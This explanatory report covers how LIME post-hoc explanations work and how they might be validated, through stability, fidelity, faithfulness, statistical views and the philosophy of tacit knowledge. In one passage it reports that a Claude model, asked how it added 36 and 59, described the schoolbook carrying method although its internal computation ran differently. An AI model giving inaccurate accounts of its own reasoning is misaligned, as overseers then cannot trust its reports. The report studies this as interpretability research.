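# What validates post-hoc explanations of machine learning models such as LIME

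## How LIME explains a prediction, and what there is to validate

A post-hoc explanation describes how a machine learning model arrived at one of its outputs, using a separate procedure that runs afterwards and leaves the model unchanged. The best-known such procedure is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME takes a single prediction, such as that a patient has flu, and returns a short list of what counted for and against it. In this example, sneezing and headache count for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can read the list in seconds, but checking whether it is true of the model is much harder, and researchers disagree about what evidence would show that it is.

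The disagreement matters in practice because LIME is widely used. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its many variants. People use LIME in fields such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

### Why a model can be opaque to the people who built it

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. A training algorithm sets the weights. It starts from some initial values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the training algorithm, but training determines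 the weights and therefore the function the network computes.

Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, described the process to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as "sort of growing" a system rather than designing its behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

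*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Burrell's list of three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, and training in statistics might fix the illiteracy. But the scale and complexity of a network with millions of weights would still prevent a designer with both the code and the training from seeing why it turned down a particular loan application.

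*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) divides the remaining problem into prediction opacity and learning opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing which real-world patterns the finished function encodes. Learning opacity is not knowing how the weights evolved during training, and even designers who can watch every step face it. Stein and Raidl attribute it to the training process, in which the result depends sensitively on the initial weights and training data, and each update feeds back into the next. They conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible. LIME addresses only prediction opacity, and only a small part of it at a time.

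### What makes an explanation post-hoc and local

One way to avoid opacity is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Post-hoc methods explain an opaque model that people want to keep, usually because it is more accurate. Some of these methods rely on the internals of a particular type of model, but LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it uses only inputs and outputs. The same code can therefore explain a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined) or a model on somebody else's server.

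A local explanation covers the model's behaviour at or near one input, while a global explanation covers the whole model. The hope is that a function too complex to summarise as a whole may still be simple near one point. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call local post-hoc algorithms the most prominent current way to obtain explanations, including for decisions about loans, university places and job interviews. They also list complaints that different algorithms give conflicting explanations of the same decision, that the results change with the settings, and that a dishonest provider can manipulate them.

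### The procedure, step by step

LIME first describes the input using features that a person can understand. The model may work on raw pixel values or on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and a reader could not make sense of a list of influential embedding coordinates. LIME instead uses one on/off feature per word for text, and one per superpixel (a patch of adjoining pixels with similar colours) for images. The input to be explained has every feature on, so it is written as a row of ones.

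LIME then makes altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs each copy through the model. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a classifier gives a 0.99 probability of being spam. The probability stays at 0.99 without "Christmas" but drops to 0.17 without "For" and "channel!".

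Copies that differ a great deal from the original are poor evidence about the model's behaviour near it, so LIME weights each copy by closeness. In Molnar's example the closeness weight is simply the share of words left, so that a copy missing one word of seven gets 6/7, or 0.86. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential formula instead:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the input x and the altered copy z. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and a larger σ gives a wider neighbourhood.

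Finally, LIME fits a simple formula, called the surrogate, to the weighted copies. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. For the YouTube comment, "channel!" gets a large positive coefficient and "visit" gets zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem. Let f be the model and g a candidate surrogate. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

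The first term measures how badly the surrogate misses the model's outputs, as a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies, and z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy z. An error on a close copy adds more to the sum than an equal error on a distant one. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to K features by making the penalty zero if g uses at most K and infinite if it uses more. Checking every set of K features would take far too long, so LIME selects features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the coefficients of the selected features by least squares.

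Most users presumably leave LIME's settings at their defaults. The software package's documentation gives these as 5,000 altered copies for a row of a table and 1,000 for an image. The default kernel width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from, and knows of no good way to find the right width. For tables, the package also draws its copies by default around the average of the training data rather than around the input being explained, which is odd for a method described as "local".

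Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two cases in which LIME can fail. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a property of the whole image, which cannot be expressed by switching patches on and off. If a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no short linear formula that fits it there.

### A worked example with two features

Take an input with just two on/off features, say a message of two words, and a model that outputs the probability that the message is spam. There are only four possible copies, so LIME can try them all. Suppose that switching off a feature halves the closeness weight. (The exponential formula gives exactly this pattern for a suitable σ.) The least-squares surrogate is then approximately

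g = −0.07 + 0.5 × first + 0.4 × second

and it compares with the model as follows.

| Copy | Model's output | Closeness weight | Surrogate's output | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.9 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.009 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.009 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.018 |

The errors add up to 0.04. To judge whether that is a lot, compare it with how much the outputs vary in the first place. Their weighted mean is 1.2 / 2.25, or 0.53, and the weighted squared deviations from that mean add up to 0.245. The weighted R-squared, the share of the variation that the surrogate reproduces, is therefore 1 − 0.04/0.245, or about 0.84. The LIME package reports an R-squared with each fit. (Its default is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, so it would return somewhat smaller ones here.)

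The complexity penalty has had no effect so far, because a limit of K = 2 allows both features. With K = 1, the best surrogate is 0.2 + 0.5 × first, and R-squared falls to 0.51, so the shorter explanation is less accurate.

A user of this model would see two bars, 0.5 for the first word and 0.4 for the second, and would probably conclude that both words push the message towards spam about equally. There are three different ways to judge that conclusion.

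### Stability, fidelity and faithfulness

An estimate is stable if LIME would return much the same formula when someone reruns it or slightly alters its settings. With two features and all four copies, a rerun changes nothing. But a text of fifty words has about 10^15 possible copies, and LIME sees only a few thousand of them. We can imitate that situation in the small example by leaving out one copy. Without "neither", the coefficients become 0.7 and 0.6. Without "only the first", they become 0.7 and 0, so the second word seems not to matter. Without "only the second", they become 0.1 and 0.6. Each of these formulas fits its three remaining copies perfectly, so the user could not detect the problem from the R-squared.

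The kernel width matters too. The coefficients are 0.4 and 0.3 if all four copies have equal weight, and they approach 0.7 and 0.6 as the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero. The two words keep the same order here, but in other cases the order can change. Molnar shows a model with one feature where a different width reverses the explanation.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured such effects on artificial data. They divided the data into six regions with a decision tree and let three of eight features determine the label in each region. They then trained a random forest, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. In several regions, LIME mostly returned the features that separate the regions from one another and missed the ones that determined the label within the region. When they cut the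 sampling distance for one of these points to a tenth, LIME returned the right local features. The experiment compares LIME's explanation of the forest with the rule behind the data, which the forest may not have learned. But the result at the smaller distance suggests that the forest did depend on the local features there, and that LIME's default setting had hidden this.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's near the input. By this measure the example does fairly well, with an R-squared of 0.84. The surrogate does worst on the message with neither word, where it predicts a probability below zero. Knab and colleagues treat poor fidelity and poor stability as separate defects of LIME, each with its own literature on how to fix it. The missing-copy exercise shows why, since three surrogates can all match the copies they were fitted to and still contradict one another.

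Faithfulness concerns the process: is the explanation true of how the model produced its output? Here the two-word example goes wrong in a more interesting way. The following rule reproduces all four outputs exactly:

f = 0.2 + 0.1 × first + 0.6 × (first and second together)

If the model works like this, the second word does nothing on its own. The combination changes the output, as with "free" followed by "prize". The surrogate's 0.4 is still correct as a weighted average, since the second word adds 0.6 when the first is present and 0 when it is absent, and LIME's closeness weights count the former case double. But nothing in the model adds 0.4 for the second word. The model might also store the four answers in a table and look them up instead of using a combination rule. The two models would be extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. LIME would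 return the same explanation for both because it uses only inputs and outputs. Improving the fit would not help, since even a surrogate with a perfect R-squared would be the same for both models.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They find that much of the research on language systems relies on this assumption, usually without stating it, and they don't defend it themselves. The rule and the table are a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a second assumption, behind explanations that score each part of the input, that the parts contribute independently. The two-word model violates this assumption too.

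Researchers at Anthropic found an example of this gap when they traced the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while a parallel path worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method also gives 95, so no check on the outputs for this sum could have exposed the mismatch. The explanation was the model's own text rather than a fitted surrogate, but the problem is the same.

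Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, which this report calls fidelity. Keeping fidelity separate from faithfulness makes much of the later dispute over whether LIME is "faithful" easier to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any simplification loses something and a strictly faithful explanation is probably a "unicorn". Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. Part of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, examines whether existing measures reliably assess the faithfulness of the reasoning steps that language models write out.

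### Trust in a prediction, in a model and in an explanation

The LIME paper presents explanations as a way to build trust. It distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use.

In one of the paper's examples, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. It is reasonable to trust many of the classifier's individual predictions on such posts, since they are nearly always correct, but not to trust the classifier itself on posts with different headers.

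That argument works only if the explanation is right about the classifier, so users must also decide whether to trust the explanation itself. They often have no independent way to check it, but in the newsgroup case the training data offered some support. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a classifier could easily have learned to rely on the word.

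Zhang and colleagues asked when an explanation can be trusted, and one of their cases shows how easily consistency can be mistaken for faithfulness to the model. They had no access to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, so they trained a random forest to imitate its scores. They then ran LIME 50 times on each of two people whom COMPAS had rated high-risk. They considered the explanations trustworthy because the same features, including race and age, came up run after run and for both people. But a procedure that returned "race and age" for every defendant, whatever the model did, would also have passed this test. Even an explanation faithful to the random forest would need a further step to count as an explanation of COMPAS.

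An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the first kind of explanation more convincing, so they would rely on correct answers more often and do better at their task, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score for the model's reasoning. Sun therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal) as separate qualities.

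Views differ on what validates an explanation. On the most modest view, it is enough that the surrogate statistically fits the model's outputs well near the input and comes out much the same on every run. A far more demanding view, with roots in the philosophy of language, requires the explanation to state a rule that the system tacitly knows. This rule must be mirrored in the causes of the system's behaviour, so researchers can look for it in the system's internals. Philosophers of science have suggested treating the surrogate as an idealised model, strictly false like a frictionless plane, and judging it by how much it helps people understand the real system. Trust can also rest on tested reliability, the standard that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies to both scientific instruments and algorithms. By this standard, a tool that gives the right outputs consistently enough is reliable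 within the range of conditions tested.

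## The view that a good statistical fit is enough

The most modest view of post-hoc explanation holds LIME's coefficients to the same standard as other summary statistics, such as an average income. Statisticians judge an average by what it estimates, how well it represents the data and how much it would change with a different sample, not by whether it describes how anybody earns a living. On this view, LIME's coefficients summarise part of a model's behaviour, and the summary is valid if it fits well and its margin of error is small.

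People can actually meet this standard, which is a large part of its appeal. It requires only inputs and outputs, so anyone who doubts an explanation can draw fresh copies of the input and check the fit. It also avoids the argument about what an explanation is. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, define a "statistic of a function" as any rule

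F(f, D, x)

that takes a function f, a probability distribution D over inputs and, if needed, one particular input x, and returns a number or a short list of numbers. A model's error rate fits this definition, and so do its slope at a point, the usual measures of fairness and LIME. Bordt and colleagues conclude that work on post-hoc explanation is applied statistics, with learned functions in place of datasets. They do not think that this makes every such explanation a good one. A statistic must also have a clear link to some question that people want answered, and LIME has trouble with that condition.

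### Tests with known answers

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran three simulated experiments on classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, training on 1,600 of each and testing on the other 400, and limited every explanation to ten words.

For the first experiment, they needed models whose important words they already knew. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree that each used at most ten words for any one review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. On average it found more than 90%, for both models and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which keeps removing the most influential remaining word until the prediction flips, did much worse on the decision tree, where removing a single word often changes nothing.

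The second experiment tested trust in single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labelled a quarter of the words untrustworthy, as if a user knew they would be useless outside the training data. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if deleting all of those words from the review changed it. The simulated user saw only LIME's formula, and distrusted the prediction if removing the untrustworthy words changed the formula's answer. Over 100 runs, LIME separated trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions significantly better than three other methods did, for all four kinds of classifier, including a random forest of 1,000 trees. The other methods led simulated users to trust either too many predictions or too few.

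In the third experiment, simulated users chose between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words, each of which appeared in 20% of one class and 10% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests until the two had validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart, so users could not identify the better model from its validation accuracy. Each user read a few explanations, marked any artificial words as untrustworthy and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Over 800 runs, users chose the better model more often with LIME than with the greedy method. LIME did best when an algorithm picked a varied set of reviews to explain instead of a random set.

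These are good tests of LIME as a statistic. The second is demanding, because the formula has to predict what happens when many words disappear at once. But it judges LIME against the model's output after words are deleted, which is what LIME samples. Only the first experiment compares LIME with something known about how the model was built, and it checks which words LIME finds, not what LIME reports about how they combine. Ribeiro and colleagues also gave LIME 15,000 copies per explanation and tuned its settings by cross-validation, which most users presumably don't do.

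### What LIME's coefficients estimate

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) were the first to work out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of perturbed copies of the input grows, using a simplified version of LIME for tabular data. They started with linear models because there is little reason to trust a method on a deep network if it cannot explain a model that people can already read.

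LIME handles a table differently from a text. It divides each column into bins, by default four with equal shares of the training data, and a feature is "on" in a copy if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the input's. For a linear model in which feature j has slope a, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for LIME's coefficient amounts to

a × (average of feature j inside the input's bin − its average outside that bin)

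where both averages are over the copies, weighted by closeness. The coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero. Garreau and von Luxburg took this as good news, since LIME does pick up features that matter.

One experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a model that computed 10 × the first feature − 10 × the second and ignored eight others. The two slopes are equally steep, but at a kernel width of 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, only the second coefficient disappeared, because the two averages in its formula happened to be equal. A user would have concluded that the model ignored its second feature. Garreau and von Luxburg advised against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

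Later the same year, they analysed the default settings of the real software in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). The package measures closeness by counting how many features have left the input's bin, so all values outside the bin get the same weight. For linear models this removes the dependence on kernel width, but the number of bins can now cause the same problem. For example, a feature might be spread evenly between −10 and 10, with a slope of 1 and an input of 1. With four bins, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The other three bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, or −0.83 overall, so the coefficient is 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one, where the average is 0. The other bins also average 0 overall, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. In Garreau and von Luxburg's test with ten features, moving from four bins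 to five wiped out the whole explanation.

They regard this as a defect, and it is one for anyone who wants to know whether a feature matters. But the coefficient correctly measures something else, which is how much higher the output is when the feature's value is in its present range than when it is elsewhere. For a straight line and a middle range, that difference is zero, because the lower outputs on one side cancel the higher outputs on the other.

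The question stays the same for models that are not linear, at least when the kernel is wide. The coefficient is then the model's average output on copies inside the bin minus its average output on copies outside. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle on definite values for practically any model, and that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. They also found two awkward consequences:

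- Any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently.
- For a non-linear model, the sign of a coefficient can depend on the kernel width. In a model trained on data about wines, one feature counted against the prediction at some widths and in favour of it at others.

Similar results followed for other kinds of data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derived a formula for the coefficients of words and showed that they make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) found that, for smooth models, the coefficient of an image patch resembles the sum of integrated gradients over its pixels. Integrated gradients are another explanation method, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a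 blank image to the real one. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods start from quite different ideas.

### How far the estimate can be off

These formulas describe what LIME would return with unlimited copies. In practice it draws a finite random sample, and critics object that two runs can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues list this random sampling as one of three sources of uncertainty in LIME, along with its settings and differences between inputs.

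On the statistical view, variation between runs is ordinary sampling error, and the remedy is to measure it and draw more copies. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many copies. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses the central limit theorem, by which averages over large samples follow a bell curve. It tests whether there are enough copies for a stable explanation, so the user doesn't have to guess the number in advance.

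Bayesian variants of LIME include uncertainty in the explanation itself. BayesLIME gives each coefficient a range of plausible values instead of a single number. BayLIME also lets the user supply prior beliefs about the coefficients, which can make them more stable when there are few perturbed copies. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) warn in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* that wrong priors bias the result.

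Trying to calculate a margin of error would have helped with the two-word spam message, where leaving out one of the four copies produced formulas that fitted perfectly but contradicted one another. Three copies are just enough to determine an intercept and two coefficients, with no data left to estimate the error, so a statistician would know that the perfect R-squared was meaningless.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) proved in *GLIME* that, for on/off features, a number of copies that grows with 16^d is enough, where d is the number of features. For ten features, that factor alone is about a trillion, but far fewer copies may be enough. Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their tests on linear models with ten and twenty features 100 times each, and 5,000 copies brought the results close to the theoretical values. Using enough copies is harder for long texts and finely divided images, which have many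 more features.

Zhang and colleagues' third source of uncertainty is that explanations of different inputs can give different impressions of the same model. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, and it classified 92% of the test posts correctly. For one post, LIME returned "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" on every run, which made the classifier look sensible. For another, it mostly returned words unrelated to either topic. A classifier may well rely on sensible words in one post and irrelevant ones in the next. If so, LIME explained both posts correctly, and it would be a mistake to judge the whole model by a single explanation.

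Generating more copies cannot settle which kernel width or bins to use either. Each choice leads to its own limit, and a larger sample only brings LIME closer to that limit.

### How wide a neighbourhood, and how to cut up an image

Researchers disagree about the right kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and accept the default for tables. At very small widths, few copies keep much weight, and the package's penalty on large coefficients then pulls all the coefficients towards zero. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) that the default is too wide to count as local. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the six regions supports this view, since LIME found the right features there only when it sampled at a tenth of the usual distance.

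A defender of the statistical view can say that both sides are right about different quantities. The width defines the population of altered inputs that LIME summarises, just as a pollster's choice between a town and a country defines whose opinions a poll summarises. Anyone presenting the explanation honestly would state the width and show the results at several others. If a coefficient changed sign, the user would learn that the feature affects the prediction differently close to the input and further away. This seems to me right as statistics, but it requires much more than the short bar chart that LIME's users normally see.

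The same issue is more acute for images, because someone has to decide how to divide them into patches. *A study in LIME*, a blog post from the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, uses a photograph of a lime that a neural network classified as a lemon with a probability of 0.7. LIME highlighted noticeably different parts of the photograph depending on how it was divided. The post asks which explanation is correct, and notes that the proofs about LIME's regression do not cover the division into patches.

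Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much LIME's explanations depend on the way a page is divided into regions. They trained a network on 320,000 scanned documents and used LIME to explain its predictions on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels from two standard algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, a plain grid, and combinations of boxes and grid. The table gives the explanations' fidelity and their stability, measured as the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

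| Division of the page | Stability | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Part of the gain in stability comes from having fewer patches, since sixteen coefficients are easier to estimate than several hundred. That is why a plain grid does so well and the finest grid does badly. But the text boxes also did best on a test that does not measure the surrogate's fit. Telnoff and colleagues blanked out the whole page, restored the patches in LIME's order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's confidence returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, text boxes scored 0.76 and Quickshift 0.08.

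The choice can also hide a fault in the model. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had found that covering the codes makes classifiers less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. Both explanations may accurately describe the effect of blanking out their own patches, but an auditor who saw only the SLIC explanation would probably have missed the model's reliance on the code.

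### Surrogates that are not straight lines

A linear formula cannot represent an interaction, such as the two words that signal spam only in combination. The obvious fix is to add a term for the two words together. For years, researchers have been building surrogates that can represent interactions, and two recent ones show the benefits and drawbacks.

Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's straight line with joined line segments, which can bend and include interactions. They also drew copies directly from a ball around the input instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. Across five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, the new method's typical error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older method that uses the same sampling but keeps the straight line, had an error 47% lower than LIME's, and the joined segments cut the remaining error by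 32%. The change in sampling therefore accounted for more of the improvement than the change in formula.

Some of LIME's scores in this comparison are strangely bad. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its error at the default width was 0.985, although the outputs are probabilities and always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. This is probably because the test points came from the same ball-shaped region that LEMON and the new method use for fitting, while LIME's formula was fitted to copies from elsewhere. If so, the 64.8% partly reflects a difference in how the methods define the neighbourhood.

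Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a neural network on eight datasets, using a neural decision tree as the surrogate. This kind of tree has softened yes/no splits, so training can adjust them gradually. The tree surrogate had a higher R-squared than the linear surrogate on seven of the datasets, but it was less stable on all eight. They measured stability as the average similarity between the explanations from repeated runs, with 1 as the maximum.

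| Dataset | R-squared, linear | R-squared, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs is welcome, because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That is hard to accept, since a user with several different explanations can't tell which is the most faithful. The linear column is more troubling for LIME itself, because its R-squared was below 0.6 on six of the eight datasets. Anyone who believes a good fit is enough would therefore have to reject many of the explanations that ordinary LIME produces.

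A surrogate with a good average fit can still be wrong at the one input the user asked about. In the spam example, the model's output for the full message is 0.9 and the surrogate's is 0.83. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that such a gap is normal even for linear models. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) therefore require the formula to reproduce the model's output at the input exactly. In their example, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation adds 11 points for a short credit history and subtracts 3 for low debt, which gives exactly 8.

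Koriche and colleagues judge an explanation by its relevance error, which measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the original. They proved that this error is at most

(1 + e^(−s))^k × fidelity error

where k is the number of features in the explanation and s measures how tightly the altered copies cluster around the input. With five features and s = 3, the multiplier is about 1.3, so a small fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error. With s = 0, when the copies are spread evenly over all possible inputs, the multiplier is 32 and the guarantee is much weaker. In their experiments LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, because it was free to miss the original prediction, but their own methods consistently had the lower relevance error.

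### Which question the numbers answer

Better sampling and formulas make the summary more accurate, but Bordt and colleagues argue that the field's main weakness is in what people take the summary to mean. They say that a statistic has an "interpretation" if it makes some intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, meets this definition because it answers the question "What would need to change?" and clearly does so for only one input.

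LIME is supposed to identify which features are important, but Bordt and colleagues think that it and its main competitors fail to do so. They contrast these methods with the definitions of computability that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s. Those definitions all turned out to be equivalent, which was strong evidence that they had captured the intuitive idea of what a procedure can compute. Methods that score features often give conflicting results for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

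This argument shows that "importance" is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that each method's numbers are meaningless. The formulas for tables give each LIME coefficient a definite meaning, which is the difference in average output between copies inside a range and copies outside it. But few users are asking about that difference. Scientists regularly mistake even the p-value, which has an exact definition, for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues list similar mistakes with explanations, such as assuming that a model is fair because a protected attribute like race scored zero. With five bins instead of four, a feature the model depends on heavily can score zero.

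They advise saying which specific question a method answers, and using a more direct statistic where one exists. Someone who wants to know whether a model is fair, for example, should compute a measure of fairness. They doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as "trust", the word in the title of the LIME paper. They also expect explanations to be useful mainly to people with statistical training, a very different audience from the doctor who reads a list of symptoms in a few seconds.

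For the two-word message, the statistical view supports the claim that the linear surrogate accounts for about 84% of the variation in the model's output across the four versions LIME can make by deleting words, weighted by their closeness to the original. A claim about a longer text would also need a margin of error for the sampling, and one about an image would need a description of the patches and of the colour that replaced them. Such claims are about outputs under a chosen set of alterations, and anyone with access to the model can test them. They are equally true of a model that applies a rule and of one that looks up its answers in a table.

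## The view that an explanation must state a rule the system tacitly knows

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar, even though few can state it. English speakers can tell that "Nancy likes Ben" and "Ben is liked by Nancy" are active and passive forms of the same statement, and they can recognise such pairs even in sentences they have never heard before, but few could write down the rule that connects the two forms. Chomsky explained this by proposing that speakers have internalised a system of rules that guides what they say without their being aware of it.

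Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. (The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term differently, for practical skills that people can't fully put into words.) Several different rules can fit everything a system does. Philosophers debate what makes one of them the rule the system actually uses, and their debate carries over to machine learning because the statistical view leaves that question open.

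### Rules that fit and rules that guide

An obvious objection to Chomsky's proposal is that a rule can describe what people do even if they do not know it in any sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations correctly describes her movements, but she does not need to know the equations to stay upright. Grammar may describe speakers in the same way.

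The best-known reply starts from the fact that people who have heard a limited number of sentences can understand a practically unlimited number of new ones. The best explanation seems to be that they work out what a new sentence means from what they already know about its words and how words combine. If that is right, speakers have some system of rules in their heads, though the argument does not identify which one.

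The philosopher W. V. Quine turned this into a challenge. He imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, the boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Each grammar fits the behaviour of all the boys but guides only the half who learned it.

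We can find out which grammar each of these boys follows by asking what textbook he used. Native speakers learned without a textbook, so Quine asked what could make one grammar the one they follow if two grammars fit everything they say.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, had suggested that we can infer like causes from like effects, which would make such questions easier. He concluded that if a machine perfectly simulates how a person ties a shoelace by running through a list of instructions, the person tacitly knows those instructions. People who take LIME's formula for the model's own reasoning make a similar inference. They see that a surrogate behaves like the model and conclude that the model works the same way. This is risky because the same behavior can have different causes, as with the English of Quine's schoolboys.

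### Ten names and ten predicates

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine by describing a tiny language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If the name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

Suppose a language has 100 sentences built from 20 words. One theory of what the sentences mean has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has 20 axioms, one for each word, and the meanings of the sentences follow from them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so watching a competent speaker use the language would not show which theory the speaker tacitly knows.

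Evans thought there could still be a fact about which theory a speaker tacitly knows. He treated tacit knowledge of a theory as a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A speaker who knows the 20-axiom theory has 20 of them, and a speaker who knows the phrasebook has 100. If someone with the 20-axiom theory forgets what *a* means, they stop understanding all ten sentences about John at once, whereas someone with the phrasebook could forget any one of the ten and keep the rest. A speaker with the 20-axiom theory who learns an eleventh name from a single sentence should immediately understand it with the other nine predicates too.

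Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, found a case in which the pattern of forgetting is misleading. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, retells it. A speaker has memorised the phrasebook and stores its 100 entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply fails, the speaker loses a whole row or column. The speaker has only ever stored whole sentences, and the nutrients reach the cells regardless of what they contain, yet to an observer the speaker seems to have forgotten a word.

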